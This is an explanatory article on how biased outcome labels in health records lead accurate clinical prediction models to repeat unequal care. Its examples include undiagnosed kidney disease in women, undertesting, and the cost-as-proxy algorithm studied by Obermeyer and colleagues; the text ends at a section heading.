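# Biased outcome labels in clinical data: how accurate prediction can repeat past discrimination, and what audits and corrections can do

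## What a clinical prediction model learns from past records

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's data to estimate their risk of having a disease now or developing one later. Doctors, hospitals and insurers use such models to decide whom to test, treat or give extra care. Developers often build the models from records of ordinary care. Where that care was unequal, the records can be wrong more often about one group of patients than another, a fault researchers call label bias. A model that predicts these records accurately can still repeat the inequality.

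Suppose a US hospital network wants to offer more patients a urine albumin test, which doctors need to judge how likely chronic kidney disease is to progress to kidney failure. The network trains a model on past diagnoses of the disease and offers the test first to the patients with the highest predicted risk. In *Prevalence of undiagnosed stage 3 chronic kidney disease*, Tangri, Moriyama and colleagues (2023) examined the records of 250,879 patients of 35 US healthcare organisations. All of these patients had two blood results, more than 90 days apart, in the range of stage 3 disease, a moderate loss of kidney function. Six months after the second result, 64.3% of them still had no diagnosis code for chronic kidney disease in their records.

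*Delays in screening, diagnosis and monitoring* (Fusco, Weatherall and Hurrell, 2026) breaks the same data down by sex and reports that 44.8% of the men had a diagnosis on record, compared with 29.2% of the women. After adjustment for other patient characteristics, the odds of lacking a diagnosis were still 1.77 times as high for women. The gap was in the same direction in all six databases that Tangri and colleagues used, from five countries, though it was smaller elsewhere (odds ratios from 1.29 up).

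So out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who all meet the laboratory definition, the network's training data would label 448 men and 292 women as having the disease. The model would learn that women have less kidney disease and rank them lower on the list for the urine test. Some of the diagnoses may be missing only from the records. A doctor may have recognised the disease without entering a code, or another clinic may have diagnosed it outside the database, as Tangri and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the disease was missed or just not recorded matters a good deal to the woman concerned, but it would not change what the model learns.

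### Building and testing a model

Records like these are retrospective data, which clinics and insurers collected for treatment or billing before anyone planned a model. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, note that routine data usually cover more people than a purpose-built study and represent the general population better. But routine data are also lower in quality, because they miss some outcomes and record others late.

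For each patient, the developer takes from the records a set of features, the facts the model may use, and one label, the outcome it has to predict. The set of features can be very small. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) analyses UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the probability of a urinary tract infection in a feverish child under two. Its 2018 version used five yes-or-no features: whether the child was under 12 months old, was a girl or an uncircumcised boy, was Black, had a fever above 39°C, and had no other source of fever. If the estimate reached 2%, the calculator recommended taking urine by catheter, which is uncomfortable. UTICalc is a diagnostic model because it estimates the probability that the child already has the infection, whereas a prognostic model estimates the risk of a future disease.

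Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. A flexible model can do this by memorising its patients, so developers hold back part of the records, often about a tenth, and measure performance on that part. This test detects memorising well but doesn't detect wrong labels, because the held-out records come from the same clinics, with the same coding habits, as the training records. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) notes that even a "perfect" model, which makes no error on its training data or on validation data from the same source, still reproduces any bias in the dataset.

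A model that perfectly predicted the recorded kidney diagnoses would flag every patient with a diagnosis code and nobody else, so it would make no errors on held-out test data. Yet it would flag 292 of every 1,000 women whose blood tests show the disease, and 448 of every 1,000 such men. The accuracy a developer reports measures how well the model predicts the recorded label.

### The recorded label and the true outcome

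The recorded label is the outcome as it stands in the data, here a diagnosis code. The true outcome is the condition or need that the decision is meant to be about, and often nobody has measured it. Under-recording by itself is common. In England, according to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, around 30% of people with type 2 diabetes or hypertension have no diagnosis, so a model trained on English records will put the overall frequency of these conditions too low. Label bias is a narrower fault: the relation between recorded label and true outcome differs by patient group. If doctors miss cases but rarely record false ones, the arithmetic is simple:

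*recorded risk = true risk × share of true cases that reach the record*

If a man and a woman each have a 20% chance of stage 3 kidney disease, and the shares from the US data apply to them, a model that fits the records perfectly estimates his risk at 9.0% and hers at 5.8%. A hospital that tests everyone above 7% would test only the man. If the records missed the same share of cases in both sexes, both estimates would still be too low, but the hospital could correct for that by lowering the threshold. No single threshold can correct for different estimates in two patients who are equally likely to be ill.

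A group can have a high recorded rate of disease and still be affected by label bias. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that 5.8% of African American patients and 4.3% of white patients at the University of California, Los Angeles health system had Alzheimer's disease on record. Cohort studies, in which researchers assess people in person, suggest true rates of 18.6% and 10%. Measured against those rates, the records include about 31% of the expected cases among African American patients and 43% among white patients. These shares are rough because the expected rates come from other populations. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* describes a similar pattern for transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. In that study's cohort,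 prevalence was about five times as high among Black patients as among others, yet Black patients account for most of the missed and late diagnoses in the United States.

The size of the bias also depends on where the records come from. In *Gender disparities in Swedish specialized nephrology care*, Welander, Salzinger and colleagues (2026) studied 25,478 patients with advanced kidney disease who had already reached a specialist. Among them, 92% of the women and 93% of the men had a recorded diagnosis. Women still had lower odds of a recorded diagnosis after adjustment (odds ratio 0.81), but a model trained on those diagnoses would do far less harm than one trained on the American data.

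The Swedish register also shows that which outcome counts as the true one is partly a choice. Women in the register were less likely than men to go on to dialysis or a transplant (hazard ratio 0.75). If the hospital wants to predict who will need dialysis, reduced kidney function on a blood test is not the true outcome either, and some of the difference in predicted risk between the sexes could be correct. Developers who cannot measure the outcome they care about often use a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) cites a model that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care and so favoured affluent white patients over Black patients with similar disease.

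### Measures of performance and fairness

A model gives each patient a score, and a threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the outcome, and the model flags 200 patients, 80 of whom have it.

- **Sensitivity**, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 80 out of 200, or 40%.
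- **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.
- **Calibration** is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the outcome.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that evaluators focus on ranking ability, calibration and clinical utility, and warns that poor calibration can lead to systematic over- or undertreatment.

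Fairness criteria compare such measures across groups.

- **Equal opportunity** requires the same sensitivity in every group: a model that flags 80 of 100 men with the outcome must flag 40 of 50 women with it.
- **Equalized odds** requires, on top of equal sensitivity, the same false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags (120 out of 900 in the example above).
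- **Sufficiency** requires that the same score mean the same average outcome in every group: if 10 in 100 men with a given score have the disease, so must 10 in 100 women with that score.

Developers have acted on these criteria. The 2022 version of UTICalc replaced race with fever duration and history of urinary infection. Anderson and colleagues found that this version came significantly closer to equal opportunity between Black and nonblack children.

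In practice, "the outcome" in each of these definitions is the recorded label, because that is what the evaluator has. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) points out that sensitivity is calculated from the positive cases only. A woman with undiagnosed kidney disease is recorded as negative, so missing her does not lower the model's measured sensitivity, and flagging her counts as a false alarm. A model that predicted the recorded kidney diagnoses perfectly would have a sensitivity of 100% in both sexes and would meet all three fairness criteria. Measured against the blood tests, its sensitivity would be 29% in women and 45% in men.

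### Too few patients, and badly measured features

Unequal performance can have causes other than label bias. One is under-representation, where the training data contain too few patients from a group for the model to learn much about them. Another is error in the features. Kulkarni and Visweswaran give the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen through the skin and whose accuracy varies across racial groups because of differences in skin. In this case the label may be right even though the model uses a wrong reading. More patients help with under-representation, and a better device helps with the oxygen reading, but adding patients from the same clinics does not reduce label bias.

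In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared under-representation and label bias on the same data. They trained a neural network to detect disease on chest X-rays, altering the training data but not the test data. With unaltered training data, sensitivity was one percentage point higher for men than for women. When they removed every woman from the training data, the gap grew to 6 points. When they kept the women but relabelled 20% of the diseased ones as healthy, it grew to 9 points, and relabelling 80% widened it to 40. In images of skin conditions, leaving out patients with dark skin widened the gap between them and other patients from 9 points to 11, and relabelling 20% of their positive cases widened it to 16.

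Label bias did less harm in datasets whose features revealed little about group membership. Jones and Glocker found the same pattern when they relabelled a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, across eleven combinations of image set and patient characteristic. When a classifier could tell the groups apart with an AUC below 0.9, the relabelling caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that level the losses grew, mostly for the mislabelled group. A classifier can identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of about 0.98, compared with 0.64 from photographs of the retina. Removing sex from the features therefore does little to protect women from label bias if a model can infer it from the remaining features.

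Both experiments relabelled patients at random, which is less harmful than the errors in real records. Tangri and colleagues found that diagnoses were missing more often for patients with milder kidney disease and for those without diabetes or hypertension, so a model may learn to overlook these patients in particular. The X-ray experiment shows that a modest rate of wrong labels can do more harm than leaving a group out entirely, though its percentage points don't predict the size of the effect in a hospital.

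How much label bias matters to patients depends on what the score decides. In the kidney case, a low score withholds a useful test. With UTICalc, a low score spares a child the catheter but can also leave an infection undetected. Anyone who builds or judges such a model needs to know when predicting the record well harms the people it misdescribes, and how to detect that harm. The kidney researchers could check because the databases held blood results as well as diagnosis codes, but they could check only patients who had had two blood tests. This is the problem of selective labels, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) defines as outcomes that are available only where an earlier decision, such as ordering a test, made them available. If doctors order that test less often for one group, and the database counts untested patients as healthy, the difference in testing carries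 over into the labels.

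## Tracing how unequal care shaped the recorded outcome

A diagnosis code for kidney disease exists only if the patient came to a clinic, a doctor ordered blood tests and interpreted the results as kidney disease, and someone entered the code. Any of these steps can go differently for two patients who are equally ill. Before training a model, a developer should write out the steps between illness and the recorded label, and ask whether the patient's group affects each one.

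| Step | What can differ between equally ill patients |
|---|---|
| Seeking care | One group has less insurance or lives further away, and visits less often |
| Examination | Doctors see one group later in the disease, or use a device that is less accurate for it |
| Testing | Doctors order the decisive test less often for one group |
| Diagnosis | Doctors read the same findings as different conditions |
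| Coding | The diagnosis stays in the notes and never becomes a code |
| Treatment | One group gets treatment later, or a weaker treatment |
| Final outcome | One group has more complications or deaths because of the earlier steps |

The developer needs to follow these steps only up to the point where the label is recorded. Treatment can affect a label such as death within a year, but not a diagnosis code that a clinic entered before treatment began.

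Comparing equally ill patients is hard because groups can also differ in how much disease they have. In *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, Perets, Stagno and colleagues reviewed 116 studies and traced bias to sources that include referral, admission and diagnosis. They excluded another 45 articles that showed a difference between groups but no evidence that bias had caused it.

To compare equally ill patients, a developer needs a measure of illness that unequal care has not already shaped. Psychiatric ratings of violence risk show how such a comparison can go wrong. According to Psychiatric News (2024), researchers studied 7,424 patients whom a Toronto hospital had admitted through its emergency department and rated for violence risk. Dharma and Bondy (2024) report that admission by police, housing status and severe mental illness were the main drivers of the racial inequities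 in these ratings. But if police bring in Black patients more readily for the same behaviour, then race affects who is admitted by police, and adjusting for that factor hides part of the bias.

Unequal care can affect the outcome label in four ways. The label may be a proxy that depends on access to care, the database may count a missing test as "no disease", poorer treatment may have made the outcome itself worse, or the label may record a clinician's judgement in place of the patient's condition.

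### Proxies that depend on access

Some labels, such as the cost of care, measure how much care a patient received. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, a study of a childhood obesity model, notes that cost is a misleading proxy for illness because the US health system spends less on Black patients and because Black patients are less likely to seek and obtain care for a health problem. Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn more generally that proxy outcomes may reflect access to care instead of the burden of disease.

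Unequal care probably affects which cases of postpartum depression are recorded. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study that readied a model of the condition for clinical use, cites evidence that women of colour often face higher barriers to care for it than white women. If a developer uses treatment for depression as the label, a woman with depression who never reached a clinic counts as healthy. The model then predicts who will get treatment, and a hospital that offers support to the patients with the highest scores would pass over some of the women who had the most trouble getting care.

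Poor access to care can raise a label's value as well as lower it. People without a family doctor may use the emergency department more, so a label based on emergency visits could overstate their illness. The developer has to work out the direction of the bias for each proxy.

### Missing tests that count as "no disease"

Even a label for the right disease can depend on who was tested. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, use labels defined by laboratory tests, so patients who don't get the tests are labeled negative. Developers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction who get tested.

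Chang and colleagues describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that one variable affects another. The graph has five variables: the patient's group *A*, the features *X*, the decision to test *T*, the true outcome *Y* and the recorded label *Ỹ*.

*A → T ← X → Y*, and *T → Ỹ ← Y*

Doctors decide whether to test based on a patient's group and features *X*. If they test, the recorded label *Ỹ* equals the true outcome *Y*, since the graph assumes a perfectly accurate test. If they don't, *Ỹ* is negative. The model trains on *X* and *Ỹ*, without access to *Y*. The graph also assumes that *X* contains every direct cause of the disease, which real records seldom do.

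Two definitions build on this graph:

- **Disparate censorship** means that the overall testing rates differ: *P(T = 1 | A = 0) ≠ P(T = 1 | A = 1)*.
- **Undertesting** compares patients at the same risk *r*. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if *∫ max(0, P₀(T = 1 | r) − P₁(T = 1 | r)) dr > 0*, which means that over some range of risk, doctors test group 1 less often.

Equal testing rates don't rule out undertesting. Suppose 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 are at high risk. Doctors test 90% of the high-risk patients in group 0 but only 40% of those in group 1. They test 15% of low-risk patients in both groups. The overall testing rate is then 30% in each group, so there is no disparate censorship, yet a high-risk patient in group 1 is less than half as likely to be tested as one in group 0.

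#### When undertesting opens a performance gap

Chang and colleagues asked when undertesting makes a model rank patients less well in one group than in the other. They used the difference in AUC between the groups and a second measure based on the cross-group AUC. The cross-group AUC is the chance that a random patient with the disease in one group scores higher than a random patient without it in the other. Ideally, this chance is the same when the groups are swapped.

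If two groups have the same mix of features and the same risk for any given features, and the model's inputs don't include group membership, undertesting doesn't create a gap in how well the model performs for each group. The model has no way to distinguish them. Suppose the groups are the same size and both have a true risk of 10%, but the records miss half the cases in one group and none in the other. The model would predict 7.5% for everyone. An evaluator would find no gap between the groups, although the predictions are too low for both and doctors have missed half the cases in one of them.

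One group can have more high-risk patients than another even when patients with the same features have the same risk. For this case, Chang and colleagues prove that undertesting the lower-risk group leaves no gap, given enough data. The proof assumes that doctors test almost everyone above a risk threshold and few people below it, that risk scores follow a normal distribution in each group, and that the features separate sick from healthy patients perfectly. Patients are still ranked correctly by risk as long as the chance of missing a case falls as risk rises. If doctors undertest the higher-risk group, this condition can fail, because that group makes up a growing share of patients as risk rises.

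Chang and colleagues also ran a simulation, and its results were consistent with the proof. They generated two equal groups with ten features per patient and gave the disease to everyone whose risk score reached 5. Raising the testing threshold from 5 to 7 for the higher-risk group widened the cross-group gap from 3.9 to 16.6 percentage points, while raising it for the lower-risk group instead widened the gap only to 5.7 points. The starting gap came from limited data, since a model trained on the true outcomes also had one.

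In some settings, the same symptoms mean different risks in different groups. For example, women and men may have different symptoms during a heart attack. The proof of no gap then requires that doctors weigh each group's symptoms by how strongly they indicate the disease in that group, and differ only in how strict they are. Doctors who meet this condition miss the mildest cases first. If doctors instead look for the symptoms typical of men, they will also miss women at very high risk.

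Chang and colleagues simulated this by changing how four of the ten features related to the disease in one group, while doctors kept testing by the old pattern. At the most lenient threshold, which missed nobody in the other group, the AUC in the changed group fell from 97.6% to 84.4% as the change grew, but stayed at 97.7% in the other group. Using the same testing rule for everyone can therefore produce biased labels.

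A developer can check part of this with standard statistical tests, which show whether the features differ between groups, and with threshold tests, which estimate how much risk doctors require before they test patients in each group. It is harder to establish whether the disease itself follows a different pattern in each group, because the records contain the true outcome only for patients who were tested. Chang and colleagues suggest using clinical knowledge to judge this. They also acknowledge that real doctors may not follow fixed thresholds, so the proofs are more useful for identifying dangerous situations than for certifying that a dataset is safe.

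#### How unequal is testing in practice?

Chang and colleagues then compared 337,630 admissions of white patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from a Boston teaching hospital that researchers often use to train clinical models. Doctors ordered blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays, arterial blood gas tests and a heart failure marker significantly less often for Black patients. This difference in testing is disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove that Black patients were undertested, because the comparison did not adjust for how ill the patients were.

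A later study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), compared more closely matched patients. It examined 878,134 emergency department visits at the Boston hospital and at the University of Michigan's hospital in Ann Arbor. White patients were about nine years older on average, and nurses had rated their cases as more urgent. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. The researchers then paired each Black patient with a white patient of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and urgency score. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

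| Test, after matching | White, Boston | Black, Boston | Difference, Boston | Difference, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

(Differences come from unrounded rates.)

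Matching patients on age, complaint and urgency removed most of the gap in blood counts. The remaining differences are small, though the 0.9-point gap in blood cultures means that Black patients had about 8% fewer of them. A model that uses these cultures to label serious infection could somewhat underestimate Black patients' risk. This bias would probably be much smaller than the one in the kidney diagnoses.

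The pattern reversed for troponin, a marker of damage to the heart muscle, which doctors tested more often in Black patients. A developer therefore can't assume that the records miss more disease in the same group for every test. The study did not examine why doctors ordered the tests, so it can't show which group had the right amount of testing. Matching patients on urgency could also distort the comparison, because nurses may rate the same illness differently by race, but the researchers found similar results when they repeated the analysis without the urgency score.

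Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, chose another way to hold illness constant. They compared measurements of lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, among intensive care patients who all met the criteria for sepsis. This design is useful, but it can leave out patients whom doctors tested too little to recognise the condition, because the sepsis criteria rely partly on laboratory tests.

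### Outcomes that worse treatment made worse

A correct label, such as a recorded death, can still reflect past inequality. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues cite studies that found less colon cancer screening and higher overall mortality among Black patients. If late detection caused some of those deaths, a model trained on mortality data would correctly predict a higher risk for Black patients, but part of that risk would come from the care they received.

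Suppose two groups have the same cancer at the same stage, and 10% of patients die within five years if treated promptly, compared with 15% if treated late. One group is usually treated promptly and the other late, so a model trained on their records accurately predicts a 10% risk for the first group and 15% for the second. If the hospital uses these scores to decide who gets extra follow-up, the higher score helps the group that was treated late. But if it uses them to decide who is fit enough for an operation, it may deny these patients the treatment that would have lowered their risk. For that decision, the hospital needs to predict their risk with prompt treatment, which it has rarely observed in this group.

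There is less direct evidence for this route than for unequal testing, because researchers have to separate the effects of treatment from those of illness. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a review of surgical models, describes a study of 112,077 patients in which four algorithms predicted readmission within 30 days of colorectal cancer surgery. The models were fair to Black patients relative to white patients by one common rule, which compares how often each group gets a favourable prediction. That result doesn't show whether the readmissions came from the cancer or from poor aftercare. Readmission also depends on access, since a patient who can't get back to the hospital has no readmission on record. Poor aftercare would raise a group's recorded rate and poor access would lower it, so similar rates in two groups could hide both problems.

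### Clinicians' decisions and judgements as outcomes

Some models predict what staff will do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Risk Prediction Model for Physical Restraints Among Older Chinese Adults*, trained one to predict physical restraint in long-term care. *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* describes a model that predicts which psychiatric patients will receive benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and checks it for gender bias. In both cases the label accurately records what staff did. It becomes biased when a hospital uses it as a measure of how agitated or dangerous the patient was.

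Several US studies give reason to doubt this reading. Public Health Post's *Unveiling Disparities* reports that staff use restraints in fewer than 1% of emergency care encounters, but that Black adults are 31% more likely than white adults to be restrained. *Effects of Race and Demographics on Use of Physical Restraints* (Wong, Whitfill and colleagues, 2021) found that Black race, male gender, homelessness and the lack of private insurance were all associated with restraint in three Connecticut emergency departments. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a study of 29,739 psychiatric inpatients in which doctors restrained Black patients more often and for longer. The researchers had aggression scores from admission, which help to compare similar patients, although staff assign those scores too.

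Whether restraint is the wrong label depends on the purpose of the prediction. A hospital that wants to reduce restraint by calming patients earlier has good reason to predict it, but a hospital that wants to know who will become violent needs a different outcome.

Staff decide whether an outburst belongs in the log, so logged incidents also depend on their judgment, even though they look more objective than restraints. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* examines a model trained on data from 17,703 patients. The model's false positive rate was higher for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men, and for patients who arrived with the police or had unstable housing. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*, by Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, describes a model trained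 on incidents that staff had logged at an Ontario hospital, including self-harm and violence. Its AUC was 0.69 for Black patients and 0.84 for white patients, and its sensitivity was 0.16 for Black patients and 0.38 for white patients. Only 73 of the 900 patients in the evaluation were Black, so under-representation may explain part of the difference. Uneven logging may explain another part, but neither study can measure it because both use the log to decide which predictions were right.

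*Bias in medical AI*, a review of how bias affects clinical decisions, notes that a recorded diagnosis often reflects one clinician's subjective decision. No blood test can confirm schizophrenia, for example. Valentine, Lepow and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, studied 29,005 patients with psychiatric diagnoses and used a language model to label negative sentences in their notes. Patients with a high share of negative sentences had higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and accounting for this share weakened the association between race and diagnosis. This fits the idea that clinicians' attitudes influence the diagnosis. But patients with more severe symptoms may also have drawn more negative notes, so the finding doesn't show how many diagnoses were wrong.

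#### Too many positive labels

Most of the examples so far involve missed disease. Over-labelling, where the record gives people a condition they don't have, needs a longer version of the earlier formula:

*recorded risk = true risk × share of true cases recorded + (1 − true risk) × share of non-cases wrongly recorded*

Suspected child abuse shows why the second term matters. Suppose 5% of injured infants in each of two groups are victims of abuse, and doctors recognise 80% of these cases in both. If doctors also wrongly suspect abuse in 2% of the other infants in the first group and 6% in the second, they will record abuse in 5.9% of the first group and 9.7% of the second. Because most injured infants are not victims, a small difference in the rate of false suspicion has a large effect on the recorded rate.

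*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Child Abuse Identification and Inpatient Treatment* examines US hospital admissions of injured children from 2006 to 2019. After adjustment for socioeconomic and hospital factors, Black children had higher odds of a record of suspected abuse, and Hispanic children had lower odds. This could mean over-labelling of Black children, under-labelling of Hispanic children, real differences in abuse, or a mixture. Hospital records alone can't show which explanation is right, because they document suspected abuse rather than whether abuse occurred.

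The same label can also miss many cases. *Identification of child-maltreatment-related emergency department visits from electronic health records* (Holland, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) found that diagnosis codes alone identified 47% of visits related to maltreatment. Adding keywords from clinicians' notes raised this to 82%, but the researchers had to read the charts to remove false matches.

Moving the label to a later step changes its meaning again. *A natural language processing and deep learning approach to identify child abuse* (Annapragada, Donaruma-Kwoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that US child protection services received referrals for 3.5 million children in 2017 and confirmed 674,000 victims, about one in five. A model trained on referrals would learn mostly from children with no confirmed abuse, while a model trained on confirmed cases would depend on investigators' judgement.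 Annapragada and colleagues warn that a false positive can separate a child from their family without reason and a false negative can leave a child in danger.

Cato, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, presented a model that adds a measure of neighbourhood deprivation to reduce socioeconomic bias in detecting suspected abuse. If the label is still clinicians' suspicion, adding this measure won't correct that label and may help the model learn whom clinicians tend to suspect.

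### When a model picks up the bias

Jones and Glocker use a standard rule of probability to explain why label bias does more harm when a model can tell the groups apart from its inputs. In words:

*predicted risk = recorded risk in group 0 × probability of belonging to group 0 + recorded risk in group 1 × probability of belonging to group 1*

For patients with the same features, the model predicts an average of each group's recorded risk, weighted by the probability that a patient with those features belongs to that group. The man and woman in the kidney example have the same true risk, but their recorded risks are 9.0% and 5.8%. If the features are unrelated to sex and the training data contain equal numbers of men and women, the model predicts 7.4% for both patients. If the woman's features make it 90% likely that she is a woman, her prediction falls to 6.1%. If they make it certain, her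 prediction falls to 5.8%, which reproduces the full bias in the records.

In Jones and Glocker's experiments, relabelling did no significant harm where a classifier could not easily tell the groups apart, because the mislabelled group shared the pattern that the model had learned from correctly labelled patients. Chest X-rays offer little of this protection, since a classifier could distinguish white from non-white patients on them with an AUC of about 0.94 or 0.95, even though the image files did not include race as a feature.

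In the 2022 simulations of undertesting, raising the testing threshold for one group similarly widened the cross-group gap from 0.4 to 37.6 points, even though the groups did not differ in disease or features. Chang and colleagues designed this setting for a model that receives the patient's group as an input. Otherwise identical groups can show a gap this large only if the model can tell them apart. In theory the gap should disappear with unlimited data, but hospitals have a finite number of patients.

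Removing race or sex from the inputs does little when other features reveal it, and can also do harm. If heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men, a model needs the patient's sex as an input to use the symptoms correctly.

*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested how the size of the mislabelled group matters. The researchers trained a neural network to sort mammograms into low and high breast density, using 192,090 images from three makes of scanner. A classifier could identify the make perfectly from the image. In each experiment, they relabelled as low density 30% of one make's patients in the lower of the two high-density categories. For comparison, they did the same to a random third of the images, which no classifier could recognise as a group.

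They then set the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate among the low-density images in a separate validation set, once using correct labels and once using labels with the same bias as the training data. The table gives the sensitivity in the mislabelled group, measured against the correct labels.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No mislabelling | Threshold from correct labels | Threshold from biased labels |
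|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |

For the two smaller scanner makes, the model learned to associate the wrong labels with that make, and using correct validation labels helped little. Mislabelling a random group did almost no harm when the threshold was set using correct labels. With biased validation labels, sensitivity fell by about nine points in all three random groups, so comparing them would not have revealed a gap.

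Hologic had the largest loss, mostly because of the threshold. When the model correctly flagged a mislabelled high-density image, the biased validation labels counted this as a false positive. To bring the false positive rate back to 10%, the threshold had to rise until the model missed almost half of the high-density images. With correct validation labels, the same trained model reached a sensitivity of 0.898. Being in the majority therefore does not protect a group from label bias, and a hospital can lose much of a model's value by using biased labels to choose the threshold.

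Scanner makes are only a stand-in for patient groups, and Stanley and colleagues assumed that the original density labels were correct. But the make of scanner can be related to which patients are scanned. If one hospital serves most of a city's Black patients and buys its scanners from a single company, a model can learn to link that hospital's labelling errors to the look of its images, even without any information about race.

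## A worked case: predicting cost to find sick patients

Companies seldom let outsiders see how they trained a commercial model, so researchers usually have to guess which part of the process caused a bias. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a model that US hospitals were using. They knew its inputs, scores and label, and had the patients' later costs and medical records, so they could trace a large racial bias to the developer's decision to use the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Anyone who audits a label can follow the same steps.

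### What the hospital used the score for

The model helped hospitals choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it. Hospitals therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most, and the developer used cost as a proxy for need. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers applied tools like this to about 200 million people a year.

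The researchers studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict total medical spending in the next year. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

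### Equal scores, equal costs, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues took Black and white patients with the same score and compared how ill they were and how much their later care cost.

| Score | Outcome compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Cost over the year | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Top 5% | Cost over the year | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |

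Costs were nearly the same in both groups at every level of the score, so the model was well calibrated for cost. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions. The score met the sufficiency criterion for cost and failed it for illness:

*average cost given score: Black ≈ white*

*average illness given score: Black > white*

Laboratory results and vital signs showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher. The programme itself could have distorted these comparisons by improving the health of patients with high scores, so the researchers ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

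Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The difference was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions.

As a simplified example of how this affects the score, suppose care costs $2,000 a year per chronic condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients.

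1. A white patient with four conditions costs $8,000, and so does a Black patient with five.
2. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives these two patients the same score.
3. An auditor who compares predicted with actual cost finds no error for either patient.
4. An auditor who counts conditions finds that the Black patient is 25% sicker at the same score.
5. A Black patient with four conditions costs $6,400 and ranks below the white patient with four.

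More accurate prediction of cost would therefore not help. Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, summarised this in a lecture as "accurate utilization prediction = biased health prediction" (utilization means the use of care). Leaving out race didn't prevent the bias either.

Black patients in the sample were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20. Their care also cost more on average, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but the difference in spending was too small to match the difference in illness. An auditor who looked only at average costs might have wrongly concluded that a cost label favoured Black patients.

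The hospital's data don't show why spending on equally ill patients differed. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with poorer access to planned care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder for even insured patients to get care, because of problems with transport, work and childcare. They also point to discrimination and distrust, and cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

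*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Here A is cost and B is illness, and a test that compared the predictions only with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

### What the jump from 17.7% to 46.5% means

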